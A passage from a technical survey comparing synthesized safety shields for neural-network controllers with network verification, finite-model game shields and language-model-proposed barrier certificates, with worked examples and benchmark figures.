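Interventions also look rarer when divided by all the steps in a run. Aegis intervened in about 0.006 percent of steps on average. If all of them happened before the systems settled, the rate during that period was about 1.3 percent.

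### Running time and memory

The polynomial shields increased running time by 2 to 21 percent, with a median of 5.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues attribute the oscillator's high overhead to its many interventions, but its shield intervened at only 1.9 percent of steps, and each intervention required a simple linear formula.

The polynomial is a more likely cause, because the shield has to evaluate it at every step. With 18 variables and degree four, it can have up to 7,315 terms, which adds a lot of computation compared with a network of only about 50,000 weights.

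Aegis replaces the polynomial with a linear formula and a comparison, which cut the average overhead from 2.76 to 1.28 seconds. Shi and colleagues do not specify how many steps these times cover. If they cover one run of 5,000 steps, Aegis adds about 0.26 milliseconds per step and the polynomial shield adds about 0.55. Either overhead would fit easily within the 10-millisecond steps of the 2019 experiment, although a small onboard computer would be slower than the server used for these tests.

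Aegis also reduced average memory use from 3.34 to 0.85 megabytes. Storing either kind of shield should take far less memory than this. For the pendulum, Aegis stores three numbers and a one-branch polynomial shield stores 17. The surrounding software probably uses most of the measured memory, so a version written for a drone's processor could give quite different results.

### The cost to performance

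Shi and colleagues measured performance by the number of steps a system takes to reach a steady state. The average over their eight systems was 13.3 steps with the network alone, 23.6 with the network and an Aegis shield, and 25.1 with the fallback controller alone.

They conclude that the network is worth keeping because it settles the system faster than the fallback controller does. But an engineer who needs a shield has to compare the fallback controller with the shielded network, which is only 1.5 steps faster. The shield removes almost 90 percent of the network's speed advantage. The network might still do better at other goals, such as saving energy.

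This slowdown is surprisingly large for so few interventions. Aegis intervened about once in every three runs, so each intervention would have to delay settling by about 33 steps. This may be because the average for the network alone leaves out unsafe runs that never settled, while the average with the shield includes those runs after a slow recovery.

The 2019 results are more favorable to shielded networks. They settled faster than the fallback program on all 15 systems, although the difference varied widely:

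| System | Shielded network | Fallback program alone |
|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 11.9 steps | 12.2 steps |
| Pendulum | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Self-driving car | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Oscillator with filter | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |
| Cart-pole | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |

Zhu and colleagues give no separate figures for the unshielded networks, so the slowdown caused by their shields is mostly unknown. It was zero for the seven systems in which the shield never changed a command.

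Networks may lose less performance if they train with the shield in place. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks this way on 24 simulated systems. On 19 of them, the resulting controller earned a higher reward than a network trained without a shield.

### How far the two experiments agree

Shi and colleagues also reran the older method, so their comparison partly replicates the 2019 experiment. The polynomial shields prevented every failure in both experiments, but the other measurements changed. For the pendulum with the 30-degree limit, the older method's interventions fell from 414 to 50, even though the unshielded network failed 41 times in both experiments. The search for a shield is partly random, so it may have found a more permissive one the second time.

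The two experiments also had the same number of failures without a shield for the quadcopter (182 in both) and the cart-pole (47 in both). Three exact matches would be unlikely if Shi and colleagues had trained new networks and chosen new random starts, so the experiments may share networks or simulation data and may not be fully independent.

The Aegis paper is also inconsistent about the average number of interventions, giving 313 in its table but 384 in its summary of the same results. The table's eight counts do average 313. The 384 figure is the average for only four of the systems and is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper, which tested only four.

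The paper also lists networks with up to 7 million neurons in three layers. If those neurons were spread evenly, the network would need about 11 trillion weights, far more than the server could hold, so 7 million is probably the number of weights. If so, the error affects the paper's claim that Aegis can handle much larger networks than earlier work, which it supports by comparing its figures with networks of at most 400 neurons.

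Shi and colleagues also checked their inferred models directly by running each system for 5,000 steps with the real equations and with the inferred ones. The average error was only about 0.00000003. But if the systems settled as quickly as in the other tests, most of this comparison took place near rest, where a linear model is most accurate. The small error is therefore weak evidence that the models are accurate near the safety limits, where the shield matters most.

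Statistical tests showed that Aegis's advantages in interventions, running time and synthesis time were very unlikely to come from chance variation between repetitions. The tests do not show that Aegis would do better on other kinds of systems. The eight systems tested are versions of only five: a quadcopter, a pendulum, a cart-pole, a self-driving car and a platoon.

### Larger systems and real robots

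Xiong and Jagannathan, who also worked on the 2019 paper, tested its method on 20 systems with linear dynamics and bounded random disturbances. The method found no verified controller within an hour for 13 of them. Their newer method generates a family of linear controllers, choosing a new one every 100 steps, and then checks which states the system could reach. It verified a system with 896 state variables in an average of 49 minutes, but timed out on one with 1,792.

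The largest systems were many slightly different copies of a smaller one, such as 32 helicopters with 28 variables each, so they may be easier to handle than a single machine with 896 interacting variables. The experiments checked safety for only 500 or 1,000 steps, except where the software found an invariant. Shi and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because, they say, its shields occasionally let unsafe commands through. Xiong and Jagannathan, however, recorded no violations during shielded training on any of their 24 systems.

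Recent tests of other kinds of shields suggest what difficulties arise outside these benchmarks. In November 2026, Lv and colleagues compared their repair method with a shield that plans ahead while the system runs. In one simulated system with three new obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times in 200 runs, and 97 percent of the runs succeeded. The 200 runs took 573 seconds with the shield and 96 seconds with the repaired controller, including the time to repair it. A synthesized shield calculates much less at each step, so the gap in running time would probably be smaller.

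*CarryOn* (2026) describes a test on a real robot that had learned to move a carrot with no obstacles around. When an obstacle was added, the robot completed the task without touching the obstacle in all 20 attempts with a shield and in none of 20 without one. Because there were only 20 shielded attempts, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate with the shield is 14 percent. In a larger simulated test, the same kind of shield reduced the share of episodes with safety violations from 71.1 to 22.7 percent. This shield relies on geometric checks of the scene and is not a synthesized program with a safety proof.

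## Comparison with general program synthesis

Most program synthesis produces ordinary software, such as a function that reverses a list. Shield synthesis uses many of the same methods, but it usually fills the blanks in a program template with real numbers, and checking a candidate program is much harder.

### Searching for ordinary programs

In sketching, a programmer writes part of a program and leaves blanks for software to fill in. *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2009) gives the example t = x * ??, where t must always equal x + x. The software replaces ?? with 2. Blanks can also stand for choices between statements. To reverse a linked list efficiently, the programmer writes a loop and lists the assignments it might contain, and the software chooses which to use and their order. This took less than a minute on a laptop, and the result was guaranteed to be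 correct for lists of up to three items.

*Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) combined sketching and several related approaches into one standard problem. The user supplies a logical formula that the program must satisfy and a grammar that determines which programs the search may consider. For example, the formula might require that f(x, y) equals f(y, x) and is at least x. If the grammar allows only sums of inputs and constants, no program satisfies the formula. If it also allows "if" expressions, a program that returns the larger input is a solution.

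A synthesizer can search a grammar by trying programs in order of size. The table shows a search for a function that returns the larger of two numbers.

| Candidate | Input on which it fails | Its answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x = 0, y = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none | | |

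The software collects the failing inputs that a solver finds and skips every later program that gives a wrong answer on any of them. It generated about 200 expressions but sent only these five to the solver.

Alur and colleagues also tested a random search, which makes small edits and favors programs that pass more of the collected examples, and a symbolic search, which uses a constraint solver to assemble a program from given parts. Searching in order of size was usually fastest. The symbolic search failed to finish 29 of 57 bit-manipulation problems. All three searches were early prototypes. *SyGuS-Comp 2018* (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2019) reports on an annual competition in which five solvers attempted more than 1,600 problems.

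Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and repeatedly changes or combines the best ones. Language models can now write whole programs, usually with a set of tests to check the result. A test that reports only pass or fail provides little to learn from, as *Failed Rollouts Still Teach* (2026) shows for models that learn to repair code. On one benchmark, 78 to 98 percent of updates carried no learning signal under a common training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The paper's remedy is to train the model on whichever of its own working programs is closest to the failed attempt. On a harder set of problems, this reached 93.6 percent success after 230 checks, while the common method reached 68.3 percent after 1,600.

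### Writing a shield as a synthesis problem

Shield synthesis also fits the format of Alur and colleagues. For the small system, the software has to find two functions, the fallback controller u and the barrier certificate E, that satisfy these conditions for every x:

```
if |x| <= 0.5   then E(x) <= 0
if |x| > 1      then E(x) > 0
if E(x) <= 0    then E(1.2*x + u(x)) <= 0
```

One solution is u(x) = −0.7x and E(x) = x² − 1. The formula includes E because the system must stay safe at every future step. Without E, the formula would have to describe a fixed number of steps, and a seven-step formula would accept the unsafe controller u = −0.1x. Solar-Lezama's checks have a similar limit. In one example, the software synthesizes code that makes parallel threads wait for one another, but checks it only for three threads and three rounds.

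Alur and colleagues point out that a grammar of linear expressions in x and y contains only programs of the form ax + by + c. The search then reduces to finding three numbers that satisfy the formula for every input, as with a shield template. Zhu and colleagues describe their method as syntax-guided synthesis, and Shi and colleagues describe Aegis as sketch-based synthesis. In both, the user fixes most of the program's structure, and the software mainly has to find suitable numbers.

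The tests by Alur and colleagues were difficult because there were many possible programs, though checking each one was comparatively easy. None of the bit-manipulation problems required the software to find an unusual constant. A shield template, by contrast, may have only two unknowns in its controller, but proving one candidate safe can take minutes, as it did for the platoon of eight cars.

### What a failed check rules out

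In general program synthesis, a candidate program that returns the wrong answer for some input is incorrect, and so is every other candidate that returns the same answer for that input. In shield synthesis, even a real counterexample may refute only the proof. For example, E(x) = x² − 0.2 violates the start condition at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.05, but the controller u = −0.7x is still safe and can be proved so using E(x) = x² − 1.

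A check can also end without an answer. Cao and colleagues distinguish four results from the solvers they use to look for violations of a certificate's conditions. The condition holds if no violation exists, and the certificate is wrong if the solver finds one. The result is inconclusive if the solver runs out of time or reports only that a slightly weakened version of the condition for a violation can be met. Aegis is an exception because its counterexamples are real failures in the linear model.

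Users of ordinary synthesis also face uncertainty when a search finds nothing. Solar-Lezama says that programmers easily forget to include a choice the solution needs, such as an empty value among the possible list positions, and that finding this mistake in a partial program can be harder than debugging a complete one. Leaving a necessary term out of an invariant's template causes the same problem. A shield designer also has to supply a dynamics model, which a programmer reversing a list does not need.

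### Searching for the form of a controller

For the small system, a grammar search could find the form u = θx without being given it. Suppose the grammar builds commands from x and unspecified constants, using addition, multiplication, minimum and maximum. Of the two one-part shapes, u = x makes the state grow and u = c fails for every constant c. The 16 two-part shapes include u = cx, so the search would reach the linear controller within 18 shapes.

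A wider search is more useful when commands are limited. Suppose they must stay between −0.2 and 0.2. For u = θx to respect this limit everywhere in |x| ≤ 1, θ must also be between −0.2 and 0.2. Safety requires θ to be at most −0.2, so θ must be exactly −0.2. The state then never moves, so a system at 0.9 stays at 0.9.

The grammar also contains the shape

u = max(c1, min(c2, c3x)).

With c1 = −0.2, c2 = 0.2 and c3 = −0.7, this controller uses −0.7x near zero and the strongest allowed push farther away. It keeps |x| ≤ 1 invariant and brings a state of 0.9 below 0.5 in nine steps.

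This shape has four parts, and the grammar has 5,120 shapes of that size. For the pendulum, which has two state variables, there are 26,823 shapes with up to four parts, including the usual θ1η + θ2ω. If each took the 22.6 seconds that Zhu and colleagues needed to find one pendulum invariant, trying them all would take a week. Many are duplicates, such as x + c and c + x, so a good search would take less time. But Alur and colleagues discard duplicates by comparing programs' outputs, and a program whose constants are not yet filled in has no definite output.

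*Evolutionary Program Sketching* (Błądek and Krawiec, 2017) divides the work between an evolutionary search, which proposes a sketch, and a solver, which fills in the blanks. For a shield, the evolutionary search would choose the form of the controller, and the software would then look for numerical values for it and a safety proof.

The new form can make that proof harder. The controller with limited commands follows a different formula in each of three regions, and the proof has to cover each one. The step condition also fails beyond |x| = 1, where even the strongest allowed command cannot stop the state from growing, so the proof must apply that condition only within |x| ≤ 1.

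An unlimited grammar can also make it impossible to know when to stop searching. *What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (2015) proves that for some combinations of logic and grammar, no algorithm can always determine whether a solution exists. With a fixed polynomial template, however, quantifier elimination can in principle determine whether suitable coefficients exist.

### Programs copied from networks

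Before synthesized shields, researchers tried to replace neural networks with programs that people could read. VIPER, published in 2018, trained a decision tree to copy a network's commands. Work on programmatic reinforcement learning that year used a network to guide the search for a short program in a specially designed language.

Zhu and colleagues built on this approach but included the safety proof in the search. They also kept the network running and used the program only to correct it. REVEL later repeated the process throughout training.

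More recent work uses language models to write the controller itself. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that copying a network requires training a good one first, and that older evolutionary methods depend heavily on hand-designed languages. Its method keeps 16 Python programs and prompts GPT-4o-mini to write new ones based on the best. The model receives each program's score and evidence of what happened, such as images of a spacecraft's path, so it can look for the cause of a crash. With up to 2,000 requests to the model, the method performed about as well as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a lunar landing simulation and a car racing game.

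In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for the same landing task. Their best program has 59 lines and follows different rules at high, middle and low altitudes. Near the ground, for example, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.2.

| Method | Requests to the model | Successful landings | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 60% | 214 |
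| FunSearch | about 45 | 22% | 9.1 |
| Evolution of Heuristics | about 45 | 16% | 6.2 |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 40% | 66.6 |
| EvoEngineer, longer search | about 200 | 70% | 143.6 |

EvoEngineer provides the model with statistics about each run, descriptions of failures and hints about the task. This information probably explains much of its lead over the other two evolutionary methods. The comparison with PPO is less certain. Guo and colleagues scored programs on ten episodes during the search, and if the success rates also come from ten episodes, the difference between 60 and 70 percent is one successful landing.

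Guo and colleagues say that such code can be formally verified, but they tested it only in simulation. Their program fails in 30 percent of its landings, so it is not ready to serve as a fallback controller. It would also need an invariant, and the proof would have to cover every branch of its 59 lines.

### Language models that propose safety proofs

A language model can also propose the proof. The model can be unreliable because a solver or proof checker can reject its mistakes. Taheri and colleagues first test each proposal on 5,000 sample states, which quickly eliminates many bad ones, and then send the rest to a solver.

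One of the problems has four state variables and four commands, and its equations contain the term −0.95 sin(x1). The model included 0.8 sin(x1) in one of the commands, which cancels most of that term. A linear template could not have produced this controller, but a linear controller would have been enough here, since the same certificate still works without the sine in the command.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 of the 100 problems with the full method, but ChatGPT-4o solved only 46, up from 17 with a single prompt. Of Claude's 90 solutions, 49 were correct on the first proposal, with help from similar solved problems that the software retrieved from a database. Success might therefore be lower for a system unlike any in the database. The ten problems Claude did not solve include complicated combinations of trigonometric and exponential terms. Failures occurred when the model found no suitable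 certificate or when the solvers could not check the one it proposed.

Cao and colleagues later verified eight of those ten. They use Lean when the solvers cannot settle a condition. On the same 81 certificates, the solvers alone confirmed all 41 for systems with polynomial equations but only 18 of the other 40, while Lean alone confirmed 30 of the polynomial ones and 34 of the others. The solvers took less than two seconds on average for a polynomial system, compared with more than eight minutes for Lean.

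More detailed feedback also helped the model repair failed proofs. Cao and colleagues had it retry 26 conditions for which its first Lean proof had failed. It repaired one proof when given only notice of the failure, 17 when given the raw error messages, and 21 when given organized messages that included the remaining goal and relevant theorems.

The language model's method was also compared with five older tools on 51 systems that at least one of those tools could handle. Together, the older tools found certificates for 19 systems under their own rules, which sometimes exclude a small region around the origin or allow approximate checks. Of those 19 certificates, 11 satisfied the exact conditions. The language model's method verified 40 systems but missed two that the older tools had solved.

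A small specialized model can be enough for some problems. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, Ren and Zhao trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 100,000 systems and their certificates. They generated this data by choosing each certificate first and then building a system to fit it. For example, starting from E = x² + y² − 1, they could let x change at the rate −2x + 2y and y at the rate −2x − 2y. The system then spirals inward, and E falls at the rate 4(x² + y²).

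Once the model proposes a certificate, the solver only has to find the multipliers for the proof, which is a convex problem. The table compares this method with PENBMI, which searches for the certificate and multipliers together, and FOSSIL 2.0, which trains a neural network as the certificate.

| State variables | Language model | PENBMI | FOSSIL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 54.8% | 95.2% |
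| 3 | 61.6% | 38.8% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 27.2% | 24.3% |
| All 1,000 systems | 61.0% | 36.4% | 58.7% |

The language model's method took 1.8 seconds per system on average, compared with 24.5 for PENBMI and 14.3 for FOSSIL. But Ren and Zhao generated the test systems the same way as the training systems, so the model may have learned patterns that do not hold for real machines. The systems also have no commands to choose, so a designer would still need another method to find the fallback controller.

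In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model turns a person's driving instructions into barrier functions, such as one that limits how far a car strays from the center of its lane. The functions took different forms but expressed the same requirement, and the simulated car behaved identically with all of them. The model mainly translates the safety requirement, and a separate adaptive controller is responsible for long-term safety.

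Software agents based on language models also need guards, but their specifications are usually rules, such as who may read a file, rather than equations of motion. *AutoCedar* (2026) has a language model write access-control policies and uses a verifier to reject bad ones. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns from recorded runs how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when the risk is too high. In simulated household tasks, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behavior by 65 percent and preserved 80 percent of its original task completion, which is a much weaker result than a proof that a system never leaves an invariant.

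### When to widen the search

A fixed template is the better starting point for a system with a few state variables and polynomial equations. A single linear controller was enough for most of Zhu and colleagues' systems, and fast solvers are available for polynomial proofs. With a template, it is also sometimes possible to prove that no program of that form works. For u = c, a short argument rules out every constant, whereas an open-ended search that finds nothing rules out at most the programs it tried.

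A wider search is worth the extra time when command limits exclude linear controllers, or when the equations contain sines or exponentials that a polynomial approximates poorly. Language models make such searches more practical because they can generate a plausible form without trying thousands of others. The guarantee is no weaker if every candidate must pass the same exact check.

Designers can begin with a template and widen the search only if it fails, but this can miss a better controller. With commands limited to 0.2, the linear template for the small system has a safe solution, θ = −0.2, so the search would stop there. To find the controller that brings the state back toward zero, the designer would have to include that behavior in the specification.

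## Comparison with verifying the network and with shields computed from finite models

A shield corrects a network that nobody has proved safe. Engineers can instead try to prove the network safe, and if they succeed, they do not need a shield. They can also compute a shield from a finite-state model, which requires no template.

### Following every run at once

Reachability analysis checks all possible runs together. It starts with the set of initial states and calculates a set that contains every command the network could give in those states. It then calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process for each time step. If none of these sets of states contains an unsafe state, the network is safe for the time steps checked.

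Like REVEL's bounds, the calculated sets can include states that the system cannot reach, and this excess can grow at every step. Suppose a two-neuron network for the small system has learned u = −0.7x. One neuron computes max(0, x), the other max(0, −x), and the network adds −0.7 times the first output to 0.7 times the second. When x is between −0.5 and 0.5, each neuron's output is between 0 and 0.5, so u is between −0.35 and 0.35.

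The simplest method, interval arithmetic, now adds the extremes and puts the next state between −0.95 and 0.95. The true range is −0.25 to 0.25 because u is negative whenever x is positive, which interval arithmetic does not take into account. The computed range grows by a factor of 1.9 per step and includes unsafe states at the second step, even though the true state halves each time.

Splitting the starting states into smaller pieces and following each one separately helps. Ten pieces are enough to verify four steps, but verifying ten steps takes 307. Splitting each of four state variables this finely would produce about 9 billion pieces.

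Better tools track how the command depends on the state. If x is between −c and c, suitable linear bounds show that u is within 0.35c of −0.7x, so the next state is within 0.85c of zero and the calculated range shrinks. Since the first calculated set fits inside the set of starting states, the proof covers all future time.

Mitsch notes that in practice the excess limits such proofs to a few seconds of operation at most, which is too short to show that a flight of several hours is safe. Zhu and colleagues found in 2019 that verifiers were ineffective at proving safety over unlimited time, which is one reason to have a simpler program enforce safety.

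### What verifiers could prove in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for tools that verify networks together with the systems they control. Four tools attempted some or all of the 12 test systems. The table shows selected results.

| Test system | Period to verify | Computing time and result |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 5 s | all four tools succeeded in under 4 s |
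| Quadcopter | 5 s | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 58 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 6 s | CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s |
| The same robot, training for robustness | 6 s | all four tools succeeded, in 2 to 33 s |
| Cart-pole | 10 s | CORA 227 s, with starting ranges cut to 40 percent |
| Cart with a rotating arm | 20 s | CROWN-Reach 3 s, CORA 9 s, JuliaReach 66 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | no tool succeeded for all starting states |

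The longest period that any tool verified for a full set of starting states was 20 seconds, whereas Zhu and colleagues' invariants cover unlimited time. The networks in the competition had fewer than 1,000 neurons. The tools verified essentially the same systems as in 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

The cart-pole is hard because its network gives a new command every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds contain 500 steps, and each can add to the excess. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking spacecraft to its safety rule, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other craft. Speed and distance are both nonlinear functions of the state variables.

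The way a network was trained can affect the difficulty of verifying it as much as the choice of tool does. The two obstacle-avoiding networks are the same size, but the second was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single states. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster than the first. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting states into 640 pieces for the first network but only 25 for the second.

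The tools also do not all verify the same problem. One of them, immrax, assumes that the network responds continuously, and under this assumption a pendulum controller fails its test. The other three tools proved that the same controller passes when it gives a command every 0.05 seconds.

Verification can also reveal real faults. Three tools found runs in which a simulated airplane left its permitted range within two seconds. A shield might have prevented this, but the fault would still be in the network.

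### Training a network and its proof together

A barrier certificate, which can itself be a neural network, can extend a proof to unlimited time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to train a controller and a certificate together. In the usual counterexample loop, software searches for states where a condition fails and adds them to the training data. The verifier α,β-CROWN also allows a more direct method, in which it calculates a guaranteed bound on how badly a condition could fail, and training can adjust the networks' weights to improve that bound.

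For example, suppose the 0.7 in the tiny network is replaced with an adjustable weight w, and |x| ≤ 1 has to be an invariant. With w = 0.3, the next state is always within 0.9 of zero, but the linear bounds guarantee only that it is within 1.05, so the proof fails. Each increase of 0.1 in w lowers the guaranteed bound by 0.05. Training can use this slope to raise w to 0.4, where the bound is 1 and the proof succeeds.

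The software can instead split the states at x = 0. In each half, one neuron outputs zero and the other's output is linear, so the bounds become exact and w = 0.3 passes. The tutorial suggests splitting during training too, partly because counterexamples are easier to find in small pieces.

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, use a counterexample loop to make a network obey a given rule:

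1. Train a network on the available data.
2. Use a constraint solver to find up to 50 inputs for which the network breaks the rule. If there are none, stop.
3. For each of these inputs, find the permitted output closest to the network's output.
4. Add the corrected examples and similar ones to the data, then train a new network from scratch.

The test case is a household robot whose network rates how appropriate eight actions are. One rule requires the network to give mopping the floor the lowest rating when a child is within 0.6 meters. The loop produced a certified network in all 15 setups, after 16 to 65 rounds and between 14 minutes and 2.5 hours, with little loss of accuracy. A second rule, which compares the ratings in two situations, was usually quicker to certify. But one network needed 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and its error on test data rose from 0.06 to 0.16. These networks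 had at most 100 hidden neurons, and the loop is not guaranteed to end.

Both rules concern single decisions and ignore motion, but for a physical system, the motion can be built into the rule. If a network satisfies |1.2x + u| ≤ 1 for every |x| ≤ 1, it keeps the small system safe forever, and a verifier can check this without following any runs. Mitsch recommends dividing the work this way, using a theorem prover to show that a rule keeps the physical system safe and a separate tool to show that the network always obeys the rule. However, engineers have to repeat the second check whenever they retrain the network.

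### Computing a shield by solving a game

Bloem and colleagues, and later Alshiekh and colleagues, computed shields by solving games on finite models. The shield is one player and picks safe commands. The other player controls everything the shield cannot, including the network's errors.

The small system becomes finite if we divide the states from −1 to 1 into 20 cells, each 0.1 wide, and allow only the commands −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The shield receives the cell that the state is in, and its opponent chooses the exact position within that cell. The computation starts with every cell in the trusted set. Each round removes the cells from which no command is certain to lead to a trusted cell. The table shows the positive half, where −0.1 is the safest command. The negative half is its mirror image.

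| Present state | Next state with u = −0.1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.98 to 1.10 | removed in round 1 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.86 to 0.98 | removed in round 2 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.74 to 0.86 | removed in round 3 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.62 to 0.74 | removed in round 4 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.50 to 0.62 | removed in round 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.38 to 0.50 | kept, only −0.1 allowed |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.26 to 0.38 | kept, −0.1 and 0 allowed |
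| 0 to 0.3 | −0.10 to 0.26 | kept, every command allowed |

Round 6 removes no cells, so the computation stops. The remaining cells form the winning region, |x| ≤ 0.5, and the shield is a table of the commands allowed in each cell. The computation always ends, because every round except the last removes at least one of finitely many cells.

Here the winning region is also the largest invariant for commands of this size, but only because 0.5 lies on a boundary between cells. If the cells were 0.2 wide, the computation would also remove the cell from 0.4 to 0.6, leaving a winning region of |x| ≤ 0.4, which does not contain all the starting states.

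Finer grids soon become too large. With 20 cells per variable, a system with four state variables has 160,000 cells, and a quadcopter with twelve has about 4 quadrillion. Pranger and Könighofer reduce the number of states by leaving out anything that does not affect safety, but their software still lists every remaining state and works only for small models.

### Rules about numbers and time

Many rules concern numerical signals, such as the mixture of air and fuel in an engine. A finite shield can treat each comparison of a signal with a limit as true or false, but it may then issue impossible instructions. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an engine example in which an error must stay below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 in another. A shield that treats these two comparisons as unrelated could call for an error below 0.02 but not below 0.2.

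Wu and colleagues use a solver to find the impossible combinations before they solve the game, and then forbid the shield from outputting them. While the system runs, the shield predicts a number from the signal's recent values, which keeps the signal smooth. If the prediction breaks a rule, a linear program finds a number that satisfies all the rules. Synthesis took at most 1.15 seconds for each of 13 specifications, and each correction took less than half a millisecond.

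*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2025) handles more kinds of data, including whole numbers. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a language for rules about the order of events. In one example, the input x and output y are whole numbers. If x is below 10, y must be above 9 at the next step. If x is 10 or more, y must be at most x at the same step. If x is 5 at one step and 10 at the next, y must be 10 at the second step, so the shield changes an output of 11 to 10.

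Their software converts the rules into true-or-false form without changing whether a shield exists. It can then build a shield from a single winning strategy, which is faster to compute, or from the whole winning region, which leads to fewer interventions. It can also choose the permitted value closest to the network's output.

Rodríguez and colleagues report that corrections took 0.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for the older method. The 0.56 figure appears to add Wu and colleagues' times for predicting a value and for solving the linear program. When the prediction succeeds, the older method takes about 0.27 milliseconds, so the advantage is smaller than the reported comparison implies.

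In both methods, the game usually has no equations of motion, and the next input can be anything the rules allow. This causes problems for physical systems. Suppose the small system must satisfy |u| ≤ 0.1 and |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.5. If the opponent may choose x = 1, no command u satisfies both rules, so no shield exists. A designer could apply the rules only when |x| ≤ 0.5, but would need to know the invariant in advance.

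### Shields that accept some risk

If a robot can slip on any tile, a shield that allows no risk may block almost every command. Probabilistic model checking calculates, for each state and command, the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if every later command is as safe as possible. Pranger and Könighofer's software blocks a command when this probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 5 percent.

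This limits the risk of each decision but not of a whole run, over which small risks add up. In Pranger and Könighofer's tests on slippery tiles near lava, shields with thresholds of 1 and 0.1 percent allowed a few accidents during training.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield that limits the total risk cannot always be both safe and maximally permissive. A maximally permissive shield never interferes with a controller that is already safe enough. In an example similar to the one in their proof, a robot enters the left or right corridor with equal probability, and each corridor has a safe path and a path that ends in a crash. The probability of a crash must not exceed 50 percent.

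A controller that crashes in only one corridor, left or right, meets this limit, but one that crashes in both does not. When the robot is in the left corridor and the controller chooses the dangerous path, the shield cannot determine what the controller would have done in the right corridor. If it blocks the choice, it may interfere with an acceptable controller. If it allows the choice, it must block the dangerous path in the right corridor, which interferes with a different acceptable controller. Similar examples exist for every limit strictly between 0 and 100 percent. When no risk is allowed, the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues have both properties.

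Heck and colleagues therefore aim for safe shields that would become unsafe if they allowed any more controllers. In the corridor example, one such shield permits the dangerous path only on the left. Their software builds such shields gradually from recorded choices, adding a choice only if the worst controller the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The software can also learn while the robot operates, but it must wait until an episode ends to update the shield, because updates during an episode can make the system unsafe.

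They tested the method on models with 15 to about 87,000 states. In one model, a delivery drone's probability of crashing must be at most 20 percent.

| Shield | Crash probability | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| No risk allowed | 0% | 20.7% |
| Separate limit for each decision | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from recorded choices | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |

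The new shields were not always more permissive. For a drone that chose its commands at random, the shield built from recorded choices allowed 72.2 percent of them, the same share as the shield that allowed no risk. The new shields also store past choices, which took up to about 430 megabytes of memory.

### The three approaches side by side

All three approaches depend on a correct description of the system or its rules. The table summarizes the other main differences.

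| | Synthesized shield | Verified network | Shield from a finite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is proved safe | the fallback controller and, with a prediction rule, the whole shielded system | the network and the system it controls | every command the shield allows |
| For how long | usually unlimited | usually seconds, or unlimited with a certificate or a proved rule | usually unlimited, though some shields only limit the probability of failure |
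| Access to the network | its outputs at most | its weights | only its chosen commands |
| Effect of a larger network | slower search if the software imitates the network | harder proof | none on synthesis |
| Effect of more state variables | many more unknowns in polynomial invariants | more excess and more pieces to check | exponentially more states |
| Permissiveness | depends on the invariant and the override rule | no interventions | the best possible for the finite model if no risk is allowed |
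| After retraining | a proof with a prediction rule still holds, but a tuned threshold needs new tests | engineers must verify the network again | the proof still holds |

Verification is attractive for a small network that will not change, especially one that only has to work for a short, fixed period. A shield computed from a finite model suits systems with a few discrete states, such as traffic lights. It also suits rules about the order of events. Synthesized shields are more practical for continuous systems with large or frequently retrained networks.

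### Combining verification and shields

A verifier can show where a network needs a shield. The network u = −0.1x satisfies the small system's override rule, |1.2x + u| ≤ 1, when |x| is at most about 0.909, and breaks it when |x| is between that value and 1. Once a verifier has established this, the shield only has to check the network's commands in those two narrow bands, one for positive x and one for negative x.

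Pranger and Könighofer mention a 2024 method by Corsi and colleagues that activates the shield only in regions where verification has found the network to be unsafe. This saves computation at runtime, but the regions are valid for only one version of the network. After retraining, engineers have to find the regions again, or use the shield everywhere until they do.

Mitsch also suggests using the counterexamples to retrain the network. The regions that need a shield should then shrink, and the shield can cover any that remain.

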